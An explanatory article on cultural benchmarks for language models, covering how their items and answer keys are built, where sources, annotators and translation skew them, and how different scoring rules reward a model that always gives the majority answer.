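# Cultural benchmarks for language models: bias, harm and the documentation of their limits

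## Cultural benchmarks and the ways they are used

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) handles one or more cultures. Some benchmarks test what a model knows about a country's customs. Others measure the values its answers express, or how it treats people from different groups. There are now a great many benchmarks. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, of which 320 contributed a dataset. Over half of the papers were from 2025.

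Every benchmark has an answer key, meaning the answers or distribution of answers that count as correct. Nobody disputes the key for arithmetic, but someone has to decide whose answers go into the key for a cultural benchmark. Developers also train and prompt models with the same data, so that decision can affect people who have never heard of the benchmark.

### What the questions look like

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,696 multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Contributors drew on their own daily lives and drafted the questions with help from a chatbot. Five people who held the relevant nationality and had grown up in the place then answered each question. An option counts as correct if at least four of the five chose it, and the researchers discarded questions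 where no option reached four votes. Respondents could choose several options, so some questions have more than one right answer. For example, most Chinese people use chopsticks every day, but many also use a spoon.

A second kind of item has no single right answer. For example, survey respondents answer "How important is leisure time in your life?" with a rating from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses this question and 238 others from a large international survey. The model receives a few facts about a respondent, such as country, education and whether the person lives in a town or the countryside, and has to predict the rating. Repeating this for many respondents gives a spread of predicted ratings, which is compared with the spread of ratings that real people in the same group gave.

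To compare human and model answers, Zhao and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and compute the Wasserstein 1-distance, W₁ = ∫|U − V|, where U and V are the respective cumulative distributions. This is the average distance the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the human ones. If everyone in a group answers 1, a model that always answers 2 has a distance of 1/3, and a model that always answers 4 has a distance of 1. Some common measures would give both models the same score.

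*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models' judgement of etiquette with 2,633 stories for 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a dinner party to show his host how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model must judge whether this is acceptable. For Egypt the right answer is no, because leaving a little food on the plate signals abundance and appreciation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from norms in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, with instructions to make each character follow a norm, break it or do something unrelated to it. These three cases are labelled yes, no and neutral. The answer key is therefore based on a reference work, whereas CulturalBench relies on a vote. *NormAd* also varies how much help the tested model gets, showing it the rule itself, the country and a general value such as respect for the host's effort,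 or only the country.

The last kind of benchmark tests for stereotypes. One question in *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an Icelandic man and a Guinean man talking in a computer store and asks which of them has never used a computer. Nothing in the text identifies him, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the Guinean man is relying on a stereotype. *BBQ* has 325 hand-written templates, which expand into 58,492 questions. Every scene has a second version with an added sentence that identifies the person, which makes "unknown" wrong. The added facts fit the stereotype in some cases and contradict it in others, so researchers can see whether a bias overrides plain evidence. The models of 2021 were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype.

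### Four ideas of culture

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them. CulturalBench treats culture as knowledge, meaning facts and customs that one can recall. NormAd treats it as preference, meaning shared attitudes about what is good or acceptable, as do survey questions like the one on leisure. BBQ is an example of culture as bias, where culture appears through the stereotypes attached to groups.

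The remaining framing is dynamics, which the paper's abstract calls "performance". It treats culture as something people do in a situation, with a meaning that shifts with the speaker, the audience and the occasion. One of the paper's examples is *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of emotions. One of its questions is how you would feel if you did not tip the waiter. The answer key, which follows the majority among at least five annotators from each country, is guilt for the United States, Mexico, India and Ethiopia, and no particular emotion for Germany and the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six, although it was told each time which country it lived in.

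A one-line question about tipping covers fairly little of social life, and newer benchmarks test more than that. In *CultureConverse* (2026), simulated users from East and Southeast Asia ask for help over several turns and reveal their cultural constraints only gradually, so the assistant has to infer them from the conversation. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses health questions in which the user hints at a norm without naming it.

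The boundaries between the framings are loose. A dinner-party story could also count as dynamics, and AlKhamissi and colleagues list one benchmark, BLEnD, under both knowledge and dynamics. Chakraborty and colleagues instead divide the field into nine capabilities, and they usefully distinguish predicting how people in a culture would answer a survey from behaving in line with that culture's values. A model could excel at the first without ever doing the second. Researchers often call both cultural alignment. Here the term means how closely a model's answers match those recorded for a human group.

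### Cultural proxies

These benchmarks measure culture only through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for it. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers that relied on such proxies and found that none explicitly defined culture. Demographic proxies identify the group whose culture is being studied, by country, language, religion or age. Semantic proxies identify the part of life the questions cover, such as food, kinship or manners. A study normally needs one of each. The question about tissues, for example, pairs a country, Singapore, with behaviour in public places.

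Cultural benchmarks probably cannot avoid using proxies for culture. Their makers have to recruit annotators, and a recruitment platform can filter people by nationality but not by a shared way of life. Everyone also belongs to several cultures at once, by region, class, profession and faith, and which of these is most evident depends on the setting. Adilazuarda and colleagues, who are critical of much in the field, call the use of proxies a wholly sensible strategy and ask mainly that authors be explicit about it. Region and language are the most common proxies. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. A few designs try to rely less on such proxies. Varadarajan and colleagues, for example, describe their simulated users by how far they adhere to a norm, rather than only by the culture they belong to.

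### The value surveys

Much of the data on preferences comes from questionnaires that social scientists wrote long before chatbots existed. The most important is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981. It has covered over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. WorldValuesBench uses the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Its data cover 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories, with 290 questions common to all of them. An eighth wave of the WVS began in January 2024. Researchers often merge the WVS with its European sister project into a file called the Integrated Values Surveys.

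The other common instrument is the Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures by their scores on dimensions such as individualism and the avoidance of uncertainty. The current version covers six dimensions. Respondents to Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) first imagine an ideal job and rate how important its various features would be to them, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The download page, Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013*, has two warnings that are easy to miss. Users should study the manual first so that they use the module "for the right things", and translations contributed by other researchers are posted without quality control.

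Studies of language models often report their results on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from World Values Survey data. The map places each society on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), indicates how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The same text describes the general drift of countries toward the upper right as "an emancipatory moral progression". This is a judgement about which values are better, and researchers can use the coordinates without accepting it.

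Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe how a model is placed on the map. The method uses ten survey measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, an index of post-materialist values, and an index of personal autonomy. The researchers average the answers by country and put them on a common scale. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which countries differ most. The first two combinations are rescaled (x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01) to form the map's axes. The model answers the same questions, and its answers go through the same calculation.

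### Why people build these tests

There is good reason to use cultural benchmarks. Almost all the studies that Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed concluded that models were more biased toward Western culture or the English language, or performed better on them. Rao and colleagues found that larger models and better training raised scores more for stories about English-speaking and European norms than for stories about African-Islamic ones. Other studies show that the bias persists. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve mostly small models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and every model they could place on a cultural map fell in its self-expressive half. On the health questions of Varadarajan and colleagues, even the best of five leading models gave culturally appropriate answers only 20 to 30 percent of the time, and the average for Afghan users was 8.8 percent.

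General benchmarks will not reveal these cultural failures. A coding test has no questions about Egyptian table manners, so a model can top the rankings and still give poor advice to a guest in Cairo. Even if a general suite includes a bias test, that test may cover only one society. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite for comparing models, used BBQ, whose categories of bias come mostly from a list kept by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. People may stop using a system that serves them badly, and without a test of how well it serves them, its developer may never learn why they left.

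### Scoring and steering

Cultural benchmarks are used for scoring and steering. Scoring means measuring, comparing or choosing models. Steering means using cultural data to change what a model does, by training or prompting.

The most modest use of a cultural benchmark is to report a model's score. Choosing between models relies more heavily on that score. Chiu and colleagues tested 29 models and found that GPT-4o outperformed the model from the French company Mistral on European culture and the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Chinese culture, a result that a buyer might act on.

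Zhao and colleagues set aside about 15 million examples from 65,294 respondents for training. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes two further projects. CultureLLM rephrases WVS questions to produce more of them, and CulturePark uses survey data to start conversations between AI agents from different cultures. A developer could also turn a benchmark's scoring rule into a reward, the signal that strengthens some outputs during training and weakens others. Prompting leaves the model unchanged. A persona prompt instructs it to answer as a person with stated traits, and *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses part of WorldValuesBench to check whether such personas have plausible values.

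The same flaw can matter little in one of these uses and a great deal in another. In the majority vote behind the tipping question, for example, three annotators out of five can decide the answer, and Belay and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the minority's view. The exclusion does limited damage to a published score, because a reader who knows about the vote can allow for it. It also affects two models graded on the same key equally, unless it happens to favour one of them. But a model trained on the key learns the majority's answer as the correct one, with no allowance for the vote, and then gives it to users who would have sided with the other two annotators. A prompt can do the same harm, though it is easier to reverse.

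Zhao and colleagues warn that a model trained to match individual respondents in their data may mistake one person's unusual answers for the group's. Such answers have little effect when a researcher compares whole distributions. They add that a deployed model should not always base its answers on a user's demographics, even though their test requires a model to do so. Training a model on a benchmark also means that the benchmark is no longer an independent test of that model. WorldValuesBench has separate training and test sets, but the data are split by respondent, so a model trained on the training set has already seen the test questions.

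A benchmark's usefulness also depends on where the model will be used. BBQ targets biases relevant to English speakers in the United States, which is not a flaw for a model deployed there. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, repeats the BBQ paper's caution that a good result is not evidence that a model would look unbiased in another culture. A company that chose a chatbot for Dhaka by its BBQ score would be relying on a test that leaves out local stereotypes.

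### Reliability and construct validity

Two terms from psychological testing, reliability and construct validity, help to sort out such problems. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or harmlessly rewords it. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. For example, the written theory exam for a driving licence is reliable if a candidate gets nearly the same mark on two versions a week apart. But if an employer treats that mark as proof that she can drive a van through city traffic, the exam is not valid for that purpose. If her mark had varied widely between versions, the employer could have learned nothing from it. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore follow standard practice in psychology and treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

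Chiu and colleagues faced the question of validity with their own benchmark, which has two formats: multiple choice, and a harder version in which a model must judge each of the four options true or false and earns credit only if all four judgements are correct. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, got 89.6 percent on the first and about 61 percent on the second. To understand the gap, they had a simple program pick the option closest in meaning to the country's name, without reading the question. It got 40 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so a good score in that format may partly reflect shrewd guessing rather than knowledge of the culture.

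## How sources, categories and annotators skew a benchmark

Flaws like the country-name shortcut in CulturalBench enter while people are building a benchmark. The makers choose cultures and topics, find source text, sort people into groups, recruit annotators, merge their answers and often translate the result. Each step leaves out some people's views, and later steps seldom recover them.

### Cultures and topics without a benchmark

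Many cultures are missing from the start because nobody writes a test for them. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The most common, reported in 40 percent of the papers, was that the work covered only a small set of cultures.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) compared 277 cultural benchmarks with 30.9 billion web documents from two public collections of training text to find the gaps. The study divided the world into 19 regions and culture into 14 topics, such as dialects, relationships, and norms and morals, giving 266 combinations. Software inferred a page's region from its web address where it could, and sorted samples of the text by topic. Two of the authors labelled the benchmarks by hand.

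All 266 combinations of region and topic had at least 50 web documents, but 56 of them (21 percent) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of the 14 topics, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6. Of the 56 gaps, 18 concerned values, 10 social context and 10 communicative goals (what people use language to achieve). Benchmark makers had covered factual knowledge and physical artefacts better, perhaps because such topics are easy to turn into quiz questions.

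The 21 percent probably understates the problem, since a region counts as covered if even one of its countries has a benchmark. Al Ghussin and colleagues also looked at language-country pairs. Bosnian in Bosnia had three million documents but no benchmark aimed at it. Even British English, the largest pair in the collection, had no benchmark for 8 of the 14 topics.

The labels behind these counts are unreliable. When the two authors independently chose topics for a benchmark, their choices had an average Jaccard index of 0.43. This index is the number of labels two people share divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them, so if one picks norms and relationships and the other picks norms and context, it is 1/3. Agreement rose to 0.89 when any shared label or broader category counted as a match. The topic labels on the web text were worse, matching a human consensus only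 22.4 percent of the time. The authors therefore reassigned those labels at random 1,000 times, at the observed error rate, and every combination still had ample text. But they did not run this check on the benchmark labels, which determine which combinations count among the 56, so the exact number is uncertain. The regional pattern is more reliable because the authors took each benchmark's regions directly from its documentation.

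Text from a region is also not necessarily written by its people. Of the Caribbean documents, 66.5 million are in English and 3.6 million are in the region's other main languages, although most people in Cuba and Haiti do not speak English. In about a third of the language-country pairs the researchers analysed by topic, more than half of the documents came from a single website. Anyone who filled the gaps by mining this text would mostly record the views of whoever runs the biggest sites.

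### Six recurring faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose four framings of culture appeared earlier, also examined how existing benchmarks were made. They identify six recurring faults and mark which benchmarks have them. They report 20 benchmarks, but their table has 21 rows, and the counts here are based on the table.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
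| Material comes from a skewed online population | 20 | Offline, rural and indigenous views |
| A few annotators stand for a culture | 16 | Differences of class, gender, generation and religion |
| Survey scales or yes/no answers simplify moral questions | 7 | Reasons and circumstances |
| Countries stand for cultures | 6 | Minorities, diasporas and ties across borders |
| Pooled answers count as agreement | 6 | Dissent |
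| Questions lack context | 4 | History, tone and relations of power |

These marks are qualitative judgments about a hand-picked set of benchmarks, which is not claimed to represent the field. The marks are also not entirely consistent. The text criticises BBQ for posing its questions without social history, yet the table does not mark BBQ for missing context. CulturalBench and NormAd are not marked for treating countries as cultures, although both sort their questions by country, so a stricter reader would count more than six benchmarks with this fault. The mark for a skewed online population applies to 20 of the 21 benchmarks, including BBQ with its hand-written templates, so it does not help anyone choose between them. The list of faults is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new benchmark than as a measurement of existing ones.

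### Facts mined from talk about a culture

Some builders extract cultural "facts" from social media and other web text, usually in the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues argue that such methods can only capture stereotypes.

Their argument starts from indexicality, the linguists' term for the way a word or habit points to a social identity. Suppose a woman orders a "pop" rather than a "soda", and the waiter guesses that she comes from the American Midwest. Her choice of word is direct evidence of where she belongs. Once enough people notice the pattern, they start to talk about it, and "Midwesterners say pop" becomes American folklore. A program that searches for statements about Midwesterners collects this folklore, which reflects what the writers believe, and the writers may be visitors posting about culture shock.

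If this is right, a practice that nobody mentions never enters the data, however common it is. People can also keep talking about a way of life after it has faded. They still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That style goes back to the city's immigrant industrial working class, but many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

The argument is convincing about what mined statements record, but the word "stereotype" makes it sound stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues use the word in a technical sense, for a form that people comment on, so a stereotype can be true and harmless. They grant that mined statements remain useful, since the comments they record grew out of real behaviour. The argument also applies only to text *about* a culture. A Midwestern diner's menu that lists "pop" is direct evidence of local usage, and a program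 could mine menus. The paper relies on theory and examples, and does not check how many statements in a mined dataset fail to match what people do. Such a check would show whether the main problem is false facts or missing ones, which need different fixes.

False facts are easier to repair than missing ones. Members of the culture can vote on each statement, as CulturalBench's annotators did, but voting cannot recover a practice that nobody wrote down. People also hold stereotypes about themselves, so a vote can let some through. Reference works can contain stereotypes too. NormAd's rule about leaving food on the plate, for example, is a statement about Egyptians rather than a record of how they eat. Of the 57 papers in the survey, 14 percent listed the collection of stereotypes as a limitation of their own work.

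### Countries as cultures

Every item also needs a label for the culture it describes, and that label is often a country. Zhou and colleagues found that 36 percent of the papers they surveyed used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28 percent acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture differences within a group. Most of the 105 cultural alignment benchmarks that Wu and colleagues surveyed likewise represent majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, according to Bagheri Nezhad (2026) in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*.

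Dropping countries as categories would not necessarily help, because the labels that replace them may be even coarser. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise SeaExam, a Southeast Asian benchmark, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE, a benchmark of values, for using the Arabic language to represent "Middle Eastern culture". They want to keep nationality as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. Nationality is still useful where, for example, laws differ by country or a researcher wants to compare countries critically.

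The web data of Al Ghussin and colleagues support keeping that layer. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the mix of topics in documents that share a language but come from different countries. If P and Q are the two topic distributions and M is their average, the distance is √(½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)), where KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and English pages from India and the United States 0.071. Both distances are well above what random splitting produces. When the researchers randomly split the documents of a single language-country pair into two halves, 95 percent of the distances fell below 0.002.

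A benchmark labelled "Arabic" therefore groups countries whose websites discuss measurably different topics, so labelling by language alone loses information that a country label would keep. This does not show that Egyptians and Moroccans hold different values, and errors in the topic labels make it unclear which two countries differ most.

### Annotators and the merging of their answers

Whatever the label, a few people supply the answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that an annotator who answers for a religion or a nation reports her own relationship with it, which is shaped by her age, income and schooling. Hiring more annotators evens out individual differences but does not remove a bias they all share, and people recruited through one university or website may have much in common. Readers can allow for this only if they know who the annotators were, which LLM-GLOBE rarely reports,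 according to the same audit.

The format of the questions further limits the answers annotators can give. Moral Bench, for example, is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists developed from samples that were largely WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). An annotator from elsewhere can disagree with its statements but has no way to say that they leave out what matters most to her.

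Benchmark builders then merge the annotators' answers, usually by taking the most common one. Social Chemistry 101, which distils everyday norms from situations that people described on Reddit, also collected explanations. These show people reasoning in quite different ways, but the models still train on the most common answers. A merged answer hides why people disagreed. An annotator may have been careless, the question may have been ambiguous, or the society may be divided.

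Missing context makes this worse. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by the linguist Elaine Chun of Asian American high-school students who put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A student might do this to accommodate her immigrant parents, or to mock someone in front of a friend. If annotators see only the sentence, some will call it considerate and others offensive, and both groups can be right. A majority vote then gives the sentence a single label without the context needed to choose one.

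### What translation carries over

Benchmarks in many languages are translated from English. The usual source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam with 57 subjects that include US history and law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) measured how much of MMLU depends on a particular culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. They call a question culturally sensitive if it requires any of these.

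By this test, 28 percent of the sample was culturally sensitive, including a question about who votes in American elections. Of the cultural tags, 86.5 percent were Western, and 73.9 percent of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Of the regional tags, 64.5 percent were for North America and 20.4 percent for Europe. Even with a perfect translation, a student in Lagos who takes the exam in Yoruba therefore still faces questions about American voters.

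Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining questions. On average, 5.7 models ranked differently on the sensitive questions than on the whole sample, and their moves added up to 7.3 places. On the remaining questions, 3.4 models changed rank, by 3.7 places in total. These shifts are modest. In English, for example, four models each moved one place on the sensitive questions.

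Culture may not cause all this movement. The remaining questions make up 72 percent of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics also account for a third of the sample but only 2.9 percent of the sensitive questions, so a model that rises on the sensitive questions may just be better at the humanities. A smaller version of the benchmark removes the difference in size by using 200 questions of each kind per language. Results there still varied more on the sensitive questions, particularly in languages with little digital text, but the two sets may still differ in their mix of subjects.

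The label "culturally sensitive" is also easy to misread. Most of these questions require knowledge of the West, so doing well on them in Yoruba does not show that a model knows anything about Yoruba culture. Singh and colleagues say that they added no new culture-specific questions.

Translation can also damage the questions. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from twelve benchmarks for Icelandic, a language with few speakers and relatively little data. Three of them labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense, none of the three found a valid item among 250. The same model produced two translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions, but 55 percent of the items were valid in one and 20 percent in the other. The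 sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted to Iceland, contained no severely flawed items.

One of the ARC versions replaces foreign names with Icelandic ones, and so credits Louis Guðmundsson, instead of Louis Pasteur, with the process that reduces bacteria in milk. Another item is the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In a reading test whose makers said they had used no machine translation, the correct answer to one question is the country Turkey, but the option gives the Icelandic word for the bird. Other items can be translated easily but are out of place in an Icelandic benchmark, such as a question about why Nevada gets so little rain.

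One test for gender bias in the evaluation of machine translation needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation, as in the Italian *il professore* and *la professoressa*. Icelandic has few such pairs, because its masculine job titles usually apply to everyone. Of 394 occupation words in an earlier study, 381 were masculine. The model that produced the test sentences therefore generated feminine words that do not exist. Proofreading would not have fixed the problem, because the category itself did not carry over to Icelandic.

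The Icelandic reviewers often knew which benchmarks came from machines, which may have made them stricter, and their agreement was poor on three of the twelve. They also did not measure whether the errors change the ranking of models. A model might answer a clumsy question correctly anyway, but a correct answer to a question containing words no Icelander uses does not show that the model knows Icelandic science vocabulary. Bagheri Nezhad reports that the makers of DaKultur, a Danish benchmark, similarly found automatically translated data inadequate for testing cultural awareness.

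BLEnD is a benchmark of everyday knowledge that covers 16 countries. Its makers took questions that annotators had written about one country, translated them, put in the name of another country and asked people there for the answers. Locals therefore answered questions that someone from another country had chosen. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that this produces questions such as what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving, a holiday that China does not celebrate.

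### Better designs

The cheapest fixes concern translation, and they cost little compared with training a model. Ingimundarson and colleagues ask benchmark builders to prefer questions written by native speakers, and to have native speakers check at least a sample of any machine-made text. Such a check would have caught the error "Louis Guðmundsson". Singh and colleagues recommend scoring culturally sensitive questions separately from the rest.

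Branco and colleagues wrote guidelines for annotators and tested them on Portuguese culture. Questions must be short and factual, with a single correct answer that is not a list or a plain yes or no. Other rules are meant to secure an insider's view. Annotators get no definition of culture and no list of topics to fill in. They must write in European Portuguese, avoid stereotypes and ask about things that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. They may ask for the name of the first king, for example, but not for the founder of a particular newspaper.

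The remaining rules are meant to separate models that fit the culture from models that do not. A question must not mention Portugal or reveal the country through a proper name, because people do not talk that way at home. Its answer should differ from the answer in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar chatbots should get it wrong.

Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote questions under these rules, and 327 remained after a separate team reviewed them. For comparison, the researchers adapted 232 questions from BLEnD to Portugal. They tested Google's Gemini, the general model Llama, and Gervásio, a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese. Each model answered once without help and once after being told to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

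| Model | New questions, no help | New questions, with context | BLEnD questions, no help | BLEnD questions, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Without help, the larger Gervásio beat the larger Llama by 14 points on the new questions and by less than 2 on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines produce a test that better distinguishes specialised models from general ones. The results for the large models support this, but the gap between the two small models was only 1.5 points.

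In the columns with context, where the models were told that the questions were about Portugal, Llama did slightly better than Gervásio at both sizes, and Gemini's score more than doubled. The general models could evidently answer many of the questions but had been answering about another country, which suggests that Gervásio's advantage without context lay mostly in assuming Portugal by default. This default is useful, since a user in Lisbon who asks about the revolution should not have to say which one. But a buyer who treated the score without context as a measure of knowledge would pick the wrong model. Publishing both scores would prevent this mistake and require only a second run.

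The low scores also need careful interpretation. Part of the difficulty is deliberate, because annotators were supposed to look for questions that popular chatbots get wrong. Nine students in their late teens and early twenties are also a narrow group to represent a country, even with older colleagues checking their work.

Researchers also disagree about what a good benchmark should contain. Branco and colleagues exclude any question without a single correct answer, and their example is who is right about legalising abortion. This keeps out clichés and makes automatic grading possible, but it also excludes everything that Portuguese people argue about, and the remaining questions include a good deal of school history. AlKhamissi and colleagues would instead record disputes as data, allow several correct answers, let annotators explain themselves, and have social scientists help lead the work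 from the start, together with the communities concerned. Their proposal fits their view of culture better, but they have not yet tested it, whereas the Portuguese guidelines have produced a working benchmark. A benchmark builder could use single-answer questions for facts and keep the full range of answers for contested matters.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest aim called localization. Builders name one application and one audience, then test what that audience needs rather than whether the model understands a culture. A recipe app should offer substitutes for ingredients that are hard to find locally. For a health chatbot, grouping users by how much medical language they understand may be more useful than grouping them by nationality. Builders then have to say openly whom they are serving, and they can ask those people whether the answers are any good. But a test for one clinic's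 patients is of little use for judging how well a model serves anyone else, so it cannot produce the worldwide rankings that developers like to publish.

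## How scoring rules favour the majority answer

A benchmark uses a formula to turn a model's answers into a score. Researchers can survey thousands of people, record how much they disagree, and still choose a formula that gives the highest score to a model that always picks the most popular answer.

### One question under five rules

Suppose a survey question has five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", chosen by 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of people respectively. The simplest scoring rule is accuracy against a majority-vote key, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the most common human answer. A model that always answers "strongly agree" scores 1 on this question. A model that answers in the same proportions as people gives that answer only 40 percent of the time, so it scores 0.40 on average, as would a person drawn at random from the survey.

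*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for South Korea, gives partial credit instead. A model that picks option k on question i earns rᵢₖ, the share of respondents who chose that option, and its score is the average over all questions. In the example, a model that always strongly agrees earns 0.40, while one that reproduces the human spread earns an average of 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.27.

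This happens on any question where people disagree. If a model gives option k with probability qₖ, its expected score is Σ qₖrₖ, a weighted average of the shares rₖ, which cannot exceed the largest share. Moving any probability from the most popular option to a less popular one therefore lowers the score.

Other studies compare average answers. With the options numbered 1 to 5, the human average is 2.23. A model that always answers 2 comes within 0.23 of it, although three-quarters of people chose something else. A model that answers 1 about 69 percent of the time and 5 the rest of the time matches the average exactly, but it portrays a country split between two extremes.

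A related rule is the Pearson correlation between the model's average answers mᵢ and people's average answers hᵢ across questions:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² · Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

The correlation between people's average answers and a model's equals 1 whenever plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. If people average 1, 3 and 5 on three questions and a model averages 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the correlation is perfect, even though the model has removed nearly all the differences between the questions. Real models may well do this. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found models compressing all cultures toward a moderate global average.

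Distances between whole distributions avoid these problems. For ordered options, the Wasserstein-1 distance is W₁ = Σ|Uₖ − Vₖ|, where Uₖ and Vₖ are the shares of model and human answers at or below option k. For the model that always strongly agrees, this is 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 1.23 options. The Jensen-Shannon distance from the previous section also works for survey answers. Its KL term is Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ), where pₖ is the share of option k in one distribution and mₖ is its share in the average of the two. Both distances are 0 for a model that reproduces the human spread.

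| Rule | Always "strongly agree" | Always "agree" | Human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Share of respondents (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gap between averages (lower is better) | 1.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 (lower is better) | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0 |

The two distances rank the models that never vary differently. Jensen-Shannon ignores the order of the options, so "strongly agree" scores better because more people chose it. Wasserstein-1 takes the order into account, so "agree" scores better because it is closer to everyone else's answers. Wasserstein-1 is therefore the better choice for rating scales, and Jensen-Shannon for options with no natural order, such as favourite foods. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports both along with the Hellinger distance,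 so readers can see whether a result depends on which distance is used.

Studies that give language models survey questionnaires use a mix of metrics, although *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* calls Wasserstein-1 the standard in the field. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 such studies. Two used Wasserstein-1, five used plain accuracy, and nine are listed without any measure of distance from human answers.

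The choice of scoring rule affects results. Libovický scored four small models by the squared difference from the average human answer and by KL divergence between distributions. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.465 overall, 0.832 for Mistral's model and 0.276 for Llama 3, so one score is not a reliable substitute for the other.

### Reading a distribution score

A score close to 1 can also sound better than it is. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) converts the distance into an alignment score, 1 − W₁/(K − 1), where K is the number of options, and averages it over questions. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862, across 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and regions. In the example above, the model that always strongly agrees would get 0.69 on this scale and the one that always agrees would get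 0.74, though neither shows any disagreement.

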